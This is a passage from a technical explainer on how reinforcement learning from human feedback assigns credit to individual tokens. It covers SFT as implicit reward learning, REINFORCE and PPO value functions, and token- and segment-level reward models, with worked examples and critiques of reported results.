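They also construct a case in which the reward is easier to learn from limited data. Each response has $d$ features, but the reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, the error of the best reward estimator shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the two rates are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. This supports Swamy and colleagues' idea that simple rewards need fewer comparisons, but the example has only two-token responses, and the estimator is impractical to compute for large problems.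 A practical estimator has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which, for the same feature counts, is weaker than DPO's once there are more than about 2,900 comparisons. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward learning outperformed DPO as the data became scarcer.

### Imitation as reward learning

Imitation can also be a way of learning a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

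Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that one such method, IQLearn, amounts to the imitation loss plus a penalty. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and let $v(s_t)$ be the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. The loss for a demonstration is

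$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IQ}} = \sum_t \Big[-\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\big(v(s_t) + \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary SFT. The expression inside the square is the reward that the model implicitly gives to the token. Adding 5 to all the raw scores at one position leaves the probabilities and the imitation loss unchanged, but it raises $v(s_t)$ by 5 and so changes the penalty. The penalty thus ties the scores at each position to those at the next one, and training on a token takes account of what follows it.

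Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a method that treats text as a sequence of decisions with ordinary SFT, using T5 models on news summarization and school mathematics. They report small but notable performance gains, clearest in mathematics, and more varied outputs. The version they used learns only from the demonstrations, without sampling from the model, so some of the method's benefit is available offline.

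Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT and DPO from one framework. They look for a policy whose behaviour matches the demonstrations while staying close to the reference policy. Rewriting the matching problem introduces an unknown reward, and they replace it with the log-ratio that DPO uses. If total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, measures the mismatch, the objective becomes

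$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \text{constant}$$

This is the average implicit reward of the demonstrations. The reference probability doesn't depend on the trained policy, so maximizing this average is the same as SFT. SFT therefore raises the implicit reward of good examples, while DPO widens the gap in implicit reward between a good example and a bad one.

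The derivation is less rigorous than the one for DPO. The step that produces this simple form is valid only for rewards between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, but a log-ratio can fall outside that range. The derivation also treats the value of the finished response as a constant. The result is better read as a formal parallel than as a proof that SFT minimizes total variation.

Wang and colleagues recommend smaller steps in SFT because the reference policy drops out of the gradient, leaving nothing to hold the model near its starting point. They cut the SFT learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then ran the same DPO stage as before. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. With SimPO in place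 of DPO, however, the lower learning rate reduced Mistral's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 22.6% to 14.9%. The gains are weak evidence on whether SFT learns a reward, because any theory that favours gentler fine-tuning would predict them.

A more specific test used other measures of mismatch, which keep the reference policy in the gradient. With two of them, the models mostly scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT but slightly higher after DPO. For Mistral, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1% with one measure and to 23.6% with the other. So the SFT model that scores best by itself is not always the best starting point for preference training.

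## How one score for a whole response becomes an update to each token

A preference score covers a complete response, but training can only change the probability of each next token. The simplest solution is to give every token the response's full score. This moves the model in the right direction on average, but a single update can be mostly noise. PPO uses a value function to reduce this noise.

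### Deriving the update

For one prompt $x$, the policy's expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

The score of a given response doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

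A few samples from the policy give an estimate of this average. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the same score. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score doesn't change the average gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

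*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) compares this update with imitation. Imitation raises the correct token's raw score by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. REINFORCE changes the raw score of the token that the policy drew by $(r - b)(1 - p)$, where $r$ is the response's score and $b$ is the baseline. The model therefore imitates its own response if $r$ is above $b$ and moves away from it if $r$ is below $b$.

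Take the earlier answer "The capital is Paris." Suppose the model says "Lyon" in the other 20% of cases, a checker gives 1 for Paris and 0 for Lyon, and the baseline is the average score, 0.8:

| Token drawn | Probability | Push after "The capital is Paris." | Push after "The capital is Lyon." |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| capital | 0.40 | +0.12 | −0.48 |
| is | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
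| Paris or Lyon | 0.80 or 0.20 | +0.04 | −0.64 |
| . | 0.90 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

The wrong answer lowers the raw scores of "The", "capital" and "is", although those tokens are fine. These errors cancel over many responses. The average change in the raw score of "The" is $0.8 \times 0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0$. The raw score of "Paris" rises by 0.04 when the model draws it and by 0.64 when the model draws "Lyon". The average rise is 0.16, which equals the rate at which the chance of a correct answer grows with the raw score of "Paris".

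Using one score for every token gives an unbiased gradient estimate as long as the responses come from the current policy, but it adds variance, which slows learning. When training reuses responses from an older version of the policy, algorithms correct for the difference with importance ratios, one per token in PPO and one per response in a newer method called GSPO.

### Two hundred tokens, one of which matters

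The size of that cost is easiest to see in a toy case. A policy writes 200 independent tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 if the first token is 1, and 0 otherwise. The other 199 tokens have no effect. Each token has its own logit, the number that sets its probability, and the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that logit is $y_t - \tfrac12$. With a baseline of 1/2, the update to logit $t$ is

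$$g_t = \left(r - \tfrac12\right)\left(y_t - \tfrac12\right)$$

For the first token, $r = y_1$, so the two factors are equal and the update is always $+1/4$, in the right direction. For every other token the factors are unrelated, and the update is $+1/4$ or $-1/4$ at random.

The squared signal is $1/16$, and the squared noise, summed over the other tokens, is $199/16$. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the squared noise by $N$, so it takes 199 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Without the baseline, it would take 399. With exact token-level credit, the first token would have an advantage of $r - \tfrac12$ and the others an advantage of 0. A single response would then give the update $(1/4, 0, \dots, 0)$, with no noise.

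In the toy case, the noise only moves logits that don't affect the reward. A language model uses the same parameters to produce every token, so noise from irrelevant tokens also disturbs the ones that affect the reward. Developers therefore need larger batches or smaller steps.

Unlike the toy policy, a trained language model is already nearly certain of many tokens, and a token with probability close to 1 gets almost no push. If each of the 199 irrelevant tokens had a probability of 0.99, about 8 responses would be enough instead of 199. Imitation training thus also reduces the noise in later reinforcement learning. But responses have become much longer, and with 10,000 such tokens, about 400 responses would be needed.

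The assumption that few tokens matter is realistic for mathematics. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's chance of success before and after each step of its solutions, and found that most steps hardly changed it.

### What imitation has and lacks

SFT does not have this noise problem. Given a demonstration, each of the 200 tokens has its own target, and what happens at token 150 has no effect on the update at token 1. But SFT does not measure the response as a whole. In the toy case, the imitation loss counts all 200 tokens equally, so a model that got only the first token wrong could have a low loss and a reward of zero.

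Experiments on summarization show the same weakness. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested whether the log-probability of a summary under an imitation-trained model could predict which of two summaries people preferred. On summaries written by models already trained with human feedback, log-probability did no better than chance, while reward models were right 62% of the time.

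SFT also trains the model on text that someone else wrote. When the model generates, each new token follows the model's own earlier tokens, including its mistakes, and it may never have trained on such contexts. Ranzato and colleagues called this exposure bias. Suppose a model makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ per token in familiar contexts, and every token after the first error is also bad. A response of $L$ tokens then contains about $\epsilon L^2/2$ bad tokens on average. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 100$, that is roughly 5, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later tokens.

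*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of this form, proportional to $L^2$. It states the bound for the distance between two distributions over whole responses, but that distance grows at most in proportion to $L$ and can't exceed 1. The $L^2$ bound applies instead to the accumulated number of errors, which can grow more slowly because a language model can often recover from an odd word.

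### Sequence-level training from 2015 on

An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own predictions during training while keeping the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can train the model to repeat words. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

MIXER used REINFORCE with an automatic metric as the reward. The usual metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarization, count short word sequences that the output shares with a human reference. REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time from random initial weights, so MIXER first trained the model by imitation. It then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and imitation to the rest, and gradually moved the boundary back to the beginning. At each word, a small linear model predicted the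 final reward. This prediction was the baseline, which makes the linear model an early value function.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation with some of the model's own words as input | MIXER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, training the model on its own words produced most of the gain, so exposure bias was probably the main problem. In summarization, the same change lowered the score slightly, and only the sequence-level reward improved it. These were small recurrent networks, and each was trained on the same metric used to grade it. A summarization model trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, while one trained by plain imitation scored 8.16, so a better score on one metric didn't mean better summaries in general.

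Later work tried other sequence-level losses. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), the model generates several candidates for each input, and one of the losses trains it to imitate the candidate with the best metric score. Generating and scoring candidates adds a lot of computation to training, as it still does in RLHF.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) replaced the metric with a reward model trained on human choices, started from a pretrained language model and added a KL penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times as large. ROUGE scores matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained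 models, but about 50% on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

On-policy distillation, the last training step for several 2026 models, now lets a model train on its own text without giving up token-level targets, as *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) points out, but it needs a teacher model worth imitating. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) adds that a teacher can be unreliable when continuing from a student's mistakes, because the teacher may be unfamiliar with such contexts too.

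### What PPO adds

PPO became the standard algorithm for RLHF, and it treats each token as a separate step with its own reward:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r_\phi(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward model's score $r_\phi$ is assigned only to the last token. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, the end token gets a score of 4.50 and every other token gets only its KL term.

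A reward model also computes a number at every earlier token, but these numbers can't be used as token rewards because the training loss applies only to the output at the end token. In another example from the same reproduction, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end token. The earlier outputs are almost always negative, whatever the response. A response that never reaches an end token has no valid score, so the software gives it −1.

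The KL term gives each token its own number, but that number depends only on the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, so it contains no information about what people preferred. With $\beta = 0.05$, if the policy gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.4, the token's reward is $-0.05 \ln 2 = -0.035$. The reward would be the same if "Paris" were wrong. At the start of training the two policies are identical and the term is zero everywhere. Later it shows which tokens have become more or less probable, but not whether those changes improved the response. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that the estimated value of a token can mainly reflect future KL penalties, though this is a greater risk when the algorithm discounts later rewards, which RLHF usually doesn't.

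Credit assignment is the job of the value function $V(s_t)$, PPO's estimate of the future reward from a partial response. It is usually as large as the policy and starts from the reward model's parameters. PPO compares successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \lambda^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

The value after the last token is zero. This formula is generalized advantage estimation (GAE) without discounting. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the advantage of a token depends on what happens after it.

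Suppose the 100th token in the 200-token example decides the reward, and there is no KL term. An exact value function predicts 1/2 until that token and the true reward from then on. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the change in value from one token to the next, so the 100th token gets $\pm\tfrac12$ and every other token gets 0, which is exact credit. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The 100 tokens after the 100th then get 0, but the 99 tokens before it still get $\pm\tfrac12$ at random.

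A low $\lambda$ is better only if the value function is accurate. At $\lambda = 1$, the value function is just a baseline. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard proof that even a poor baseline leaves the average on-policy gradient unchanged, so its errors only add noise to a finite batch. At lower values of $\lambda$, the value function's predictions partly replace the real reward, and errors can push the policy in the wrong direction on average. The summarization reproduction used $\lambda = 0.95$ and responses of 53 tokens, so the last $\delta$ has a weight of about 7% in the first token's advantage. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that weight would be practically zero.

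### How well value functions assign credit

Researchers can check a value function's accuracy by comparing its prediction for a partial response with the average final reward when the policy continues that response many times. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this with 256 continuations per step for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on competition mathematics. At best, 65% of the value network's predictions were within 0.05 of that average. For most of training, the network was about as good as chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

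The value network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is good by the usual measure. This is probably because a network can predict returns well by recognizing which problems are easy, without identifying which step of a solution went wrong. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that during PPO training, their value network got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response.

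They trace part of the flattening to the value network's training loss. With only a final reward $R$ and $\lambda = 1$, the target is $R$ at every token, and the loss for one response splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction. The second part penalizes any variation in the predictions within the response. If the predictions at two tokens are 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.34 whether the response succeeds or fails, while predicting 0.5 at both gives 0.25.

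This can't be the full explanation, because over unlimited data the true values still minimize the loss. Prefixes with a true value of 0.8 succeed more often than those with 0.2, and that outweighs the penalty. Flattening therefore also requires limited data or some difficulty in training. Li and colleagues suggest that one such difficulty is that neighbouring tokens have almost the same context and so produce almost the same update.

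The proposed remedy is to train the value network at only three or four widely spaced positions per response. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. Three randomly placed positions gave 36.6%, slightly worse than training on every token, so the placement matters as well as the number. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 2 points.

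Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the value network's prediction at least moves in the same direction as the chance of success. In one example, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the network's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many such intervals, the prediction moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Some of the true changes are close to zero and hard to estimate, which pulls the score towards 50%. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, leaving out the noisiest intervals raised a standard network's score only to 51.2%.

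Wang and colleagues also derive an exact expression for the credit that a token deserves when the reward is pass or fail:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

If a token is three times as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in responses that fail, it triples the odds of success, for example raising a 50% chance to 75%. One value network outputs a number for each token and adds these numbers to get the log-odds of success. It got the sign of a token's effect right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network with the same loss. Average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points over PPO for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. These gains are large for such a small improvement in getting the sign right, which suggests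 that something else about the new value network also helped.

The poor quality of value networks helps explain why developers can often do without them. GRPO and RLOO use the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline and give every token in a response the same advantage. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Manning's summary of a chapter in Lambert's book, such methods are making GAE less central to current language models. PPO still beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five preference datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). But PPO also trains on fresh responses from the model being trained, so this result doesn't show that the value function was responsible.

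VinePPO is a cleaner test of whether better credit assignment helps. It keeps PPO but replaces the value network's predictions with the average result of nine continuations from each reasoning step. It reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and both mathematics datasets that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO, but the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. The larger model matched it in about two thirds of the time.

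Even these estimates are rough. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the closest estimates that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO also gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage, because estimating a value at every token of a 1,000-token response would take about 9,000 extra continuations.

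## Learning token-level rewards from sequence-level preferences

A value function assigns credit to individual tokens after the reward model has reduced a response to one number. Developers can also train the reward model to give each token its own reward. People still judge whole responses, and the model learns token rewards that combine into a response score consistent with those judgements.

*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a complete training method. The method is meant to close the gap between feedback, which covers a whole response, and the training loss, which has one term per token. Giving every token the same score makes the updates noisy.

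### The training loop

The method alternates between fitting the reward and training the language model:

1. The language model writes $K$ responses to a prompt.
2. A person or an automatic metric ranks them from best to worst.
3. A reward network gives each token a number $r_\phi(s_t, a_t)$ between 0 and 1, where $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the token. An aggregation function $f$ combines the token rewards into one score for the response, $u = f(r_1, \dots, r_T)$.
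4. Training adjusts the reward network to make the observed rankings more probable.
5. The language model trains on the token rewards for a while, and then the loop starts again with new responses.

Step 4 uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

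$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(u_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp(u_i)}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes out on top with probability 0.67 and the middle one beats the worst with probability 0.73. The whole ranking then has probability 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. For $K = 2$ the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again.

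Ranking more responses per article made little difference on a news summarization task. The average ROUGE score was 32.52 with two responses, 32.63 with three and 32.64 with nine.

Yang and colleagues refit the reward because they start from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning for the task. As that model improves, its responses become less like the ones the reward network learned from. They refit only during the first half of training, which used 25% to 30% less computation than refitting throughout and reduced performance only slightly. Refitting helped more on a task that the starting model could not do at all than in summarization, where the model already had some ability and the average ROUGE score rose only from 32.53 to 32.63.

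### How token rewards combine into a score

The obvious aggregation function is the sum, which researchers in robotics commonly use. A robot that should keep walking deserves more reward for every extra second, but a summary doesn't get better with every extra word. Since the token rewards here are never negative, a sum favours long responses. Yang and colleagues therefore tried three alternatives, where $C$ is the average length of the ranked responses and $\beta$ is a temperature:

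$$u_{\text{avg}} = \frac{C}{T}\sum_t r_t, \qquad u_{\max} = C\beta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\beta}, \qquad u_{\min} = -C\beta \log \sum_t e^{-r_t/\beta}$$

The soft maximum is meant for tasks where one excellent token can make the whole response good, and the soft minimum for tasks where one bad token can spoil it. Take a response of ten tokens with a reward of 0.8 each and another of twenty tokens with a reward of 0.5 each, so that $C = 15$. At $\beta = 2$, the value in the main experiments, the scores are:

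| Aggregation | Ten tokens at 0.8 | Twenty tokens at 0.5 | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 8 | 10 | Long response |
| Average | 12 | 7.5 | Short response |
| Soft maximum | 81.1 | 97.4 | Long response |
| Soft minimum | −57.1 | −82.4 | Short response |

The formulas in the last two rows have a problem because they sum over tokens inside the logarithm. The number of tokens therefore raises the soft maximum by $C\beta \log T$ and lowers the soft minimum by the same amount, while the token rewards can change either score by at most $C$. At $\beta = 2$, a response more than 1.65 times as long as another always gets the higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum, whatever their token rewards are. Yang and colleagues describe the soft minimum as unaffected by length, which doesn't fit their definition.

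If all the responses have the same length, the length term cancels, but the high temperature also makes the soft maximum almost an average. For example, five tokens, one with a reward of 1 and four with 0, have the same soft maximum as five tokens with 0.24 each, while their plain average is 0.20. A lower temperature would make it a real maximum, but in tests with the soft minimum, temperatures of 0.5 and below could make the optimization harder and the results worse.

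### Two ways to train on the rewards

If there are no example texts to imitate, the language model samples its own tokens and trains on a variant of REINFORCE. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[r_\phi(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big\}$$

where $t$ is a random position in the response and $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The entropy term, with $\alpha = 1/8$, keeps the model from settling on a single response too early. The factor on each token's gradient is the token's own reward instead of the response's score. It does not include the rewards of later tokens, so the method works only if $r_\phi$ already reflects what a token does for the rest of the response.

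If example texts exist, the model imitates them with a weight on each token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{r_\phi(s_t, y_t)}{\sum_{t'} r_\phi(s_{t'}, y_{t'})}$$

This is the imitation objective with learned token weights. Suppose the reward network gives the five tokens of "The capital is Paris." rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing each reward by their sum, 2, gives weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.15. Ordinary imitation, averaged evenly over the tokens, gives each a weight of 0.20. With the probabilities from the report's first example, the learned weights raise the push on the raw score of "Paris" from 0.04 to 0.09 and halve the push on "The".

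The weights are never negative, so training on an example never lowers the probability of its own tokens. They also add up to 1 for every example, so a bad summary in the training data gets as much total weight as a good one, and preferences affect only how that weight is divided among each summary's tokens.

Token weights can still change what the model writes. With enough data and a large enough network, the best probability for a token in a given context is proportional to its frequency in the training text times its average weight. If "Paris" and "Lyon" each follow a context half the time, with average weights of 0.45 and 0.15, the model should learn to write "Paris" 75% of the time. Reward maximization with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same form, in which a reward factor multiplies the reference probability. A high reward or weight does not help a continuation that never appears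 in the training text.

### Results on prompts and summaries

In the experiment without example texts, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to write five-token prompts for RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words. RoBERTa-large used the prompts to classify texts. Yang and colleagues had 16 labelled examples per class, and they ranked the prompts by how far the probability of the correct class exceeded that of the most probable wrong class.

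On SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, the average accuracy was 92.6% (standard deviation 1.7 points), compared with 90.5% (1.5 points) for RLPrompt, an earlier method that gives one reward to the whole prompt. With the same average aggregation, the gains were 3.1 points on a news classification task and 0.5 on restaurant and business reviews. Good prompts are not ordinary English. For example, "guys filmmaker filmmaker rated Grade" reached 94.2% on SST-2.

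The advantage grew with length. At ten tokens, accuracy was 86.0% against 75.8% for RLPrompt, and at twenty it was 80.9% against 65.2%. One would expect this pattern if noise from a shared reward were the cause. But both methods got worse with length. Yang and colleagues also used default settings for both, so RLPrompt might have done better with tuning.

On news classification, the soft maximum scored 83.3% and the average scored 82.8%. The researchers connect this difference to key words such as "Tags" or "Category" in the best prompts. That explanation seems doubtful because the difference is well within the standard deviation and the soft maximum was nearly an average at this temperature.

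The summarization experiments used weighted imitation on T5-small, a model of about 60 million parameters. METEOR, a metric that measures overlap with a human-written summary, ranked the sampled summaries. The final evaluation used ROUGE, so that the model would not train and test on the same metric. The ROUGE-L scores on two news datasets were:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
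| First three sentences of the article | 36.30 | 11.95 |
| Supervised training | 32.58 | 24.70 |
| Supervised training, then PPO | 33.76 | 20.02 |
| Imitation with one learned weight per summary | 37.08 | 25.11 |
| Imitation with learned token weights | 38.17 | 26.33 |

The fourth row is an ablation that replaces the token rewards with one reward for the whole summary. Yang and colleagues conclude from it that their gain comes mainly from the token level, because the version with one weight per summary had no significant advantage over the best earlier methods and did much worse on some of the prompt datasets. For CNN/DailyMail, the results support a weaker conclusion. The best earlier method there, by average ROUGE, was copying the article's first three sentences. One weight per summary produced 4.5 of the 5.6 points of ROUGE-L improvement over supervised training on CNN/DailyMail, but only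 0.4 of the 1.6 points on XSum.

Part of the jump may be unrelated to preferences, because the supervised and PPO baselines ran on a different codebase from the weighted models. A better control would have used the same code with equal weights on all tokens. Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem and shows a benefit from token-level weights of about 1.1 to 1.2 points, and 1.9 points in a larger T5 model.

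All the training preferences came from automatic metrics. METEOR rankings are perfectly consistent, unlike human ones, and Yang and colleagues warn that with very noisy rankings the learned rewards could be meaningless and make the model worse. Twenty human evaluators rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.61 for the larger T5 model trained with token weights, 2.92 for supervised training, 3.17 for supervised training followed by PPO and 3.88 for the human-written references.

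### Rewards for segments of text

Two of the same researchers later worked on a larger project that used PPO and human preference data. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a token is often too small a unit to reward, since it may be only part of a word, so they reward short segments instead.

Their method cuts the text where the next token is hard to predict. Inside a phrase, the earlier words usually determine much of what follows, while the start of a new phrase is more open. The SFT model provides the measure. A token starts a new segment if the entropy of the model's prediction at that position exceeds a cutoff:

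$$-\sum_{a} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x, y_{<i}) > c$$

The main experiments used a cutoff $c$ of 1.75, or 2.0 for the Llama model. With natural logarithms and a cutoff of 1.75, a choice among five equally likely tokens (entropy 1.61) continues the segment, while a choice among six (entropy 1.79) starts a new one. The same code can make every token a segment with a cutoff of 0, or give one reward for the whole response with a cutoff of 1,000, which no prediction's entropy can reach.

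The reward model gives each segment a reward, and the average reward goes into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at the data, where the preferred responses seemed to contain more useful phrases. PPO, however, maximizes the sum of the segment rewards. If most of those rewards were positive, the policy could increase the sum by writing more segments.

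This makes normalization important. PPO implementations usually subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, but the typical reward of a segment depends on where it stands. Openings such as greetings tend to get low rewards. With one average for all positions, the model would learn to leave them out and become impolite. Yin and colleagues instead fit two simple regressions on the relative position $p$, which is the segment's number divided by the total number of segments:

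$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

If openings have an average reward of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an opening with a reward of −0.5 gets a normalized reward of +1. The software then splits that reward evenly among the segment's tokens, so each token in a five-token segment would get 0.2.

### One reward per response, segment or token

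In January 2025, Yang and colleagues updated the 2023 paper with results for models trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained with one reward per response had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.77% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The better model, trained with a reward for each token, reached 45.81% and 49.3%. The update presents these results alongside the segment paper, but neither model used a reward for each segment.

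Three-way comparisons exist for other models:

| Starting model and reward unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT: response | 21.20% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT: token | 23.84% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT: segment | 25.11% | 30.4% |
| Phi-3 mini Instruct (3.8B): response | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| Phi-3 mini Instruct (3.8B): token | 27.82% | 27.2% |
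| Phi-3 mini Instruct (3.8B): segment | 31.05% | 34.0% |

Segment rewards did best in both models. Their lead over token rewards in the Llama model could be chance, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate of 25% a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Token rewards were not reliably better than one reward per response, since they lowered Phi-3 mini's result on Arena-Hard by 4 points. On school mathematics, which the training did not target, one reward per response lowered Phi-3 mini's score from 81.6% to 77.8%, while token and segment rewards raised it to about 87%.

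Response length makes the Arena-Hard results harder to interpret, because these win rates are not corrected for it. The Llama model's responses averaged 513 tokens with one reward per response, 622 with token rewards and 616 with segment rewards. Length may also have affected the Phi-3 ablations. When Yin and colleagues put a segment's whole reward on one token instead of splitting it, responses became longer and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 34.0% to 39.1%, but the length-adjusted result on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.05% to 25.98%.

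Normalization also had a larger effect than the choice of unit. With segment rewards and no normalization, Phi-3 mini scored 19.64% on AlpacaEval 2, barely above the 18.89% it had before PPO. The usual normalization, which uses one average and standard deviation for all segments, gave 17.34%, so a developer who kept it when switching to segment rewards would have concluded that segments don't work.

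The cutoff mattered less between 1.75 and 2.25. All values in that range did much better than 1.5, which produced shorter segments. Yin and colleagues report that segments at the better values averaged 10 to 22 tokens, or about three to seven words. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 10 to 22 tokens of English usually make up about 7 to 16 words.

### Many token rewards fit the same rankings

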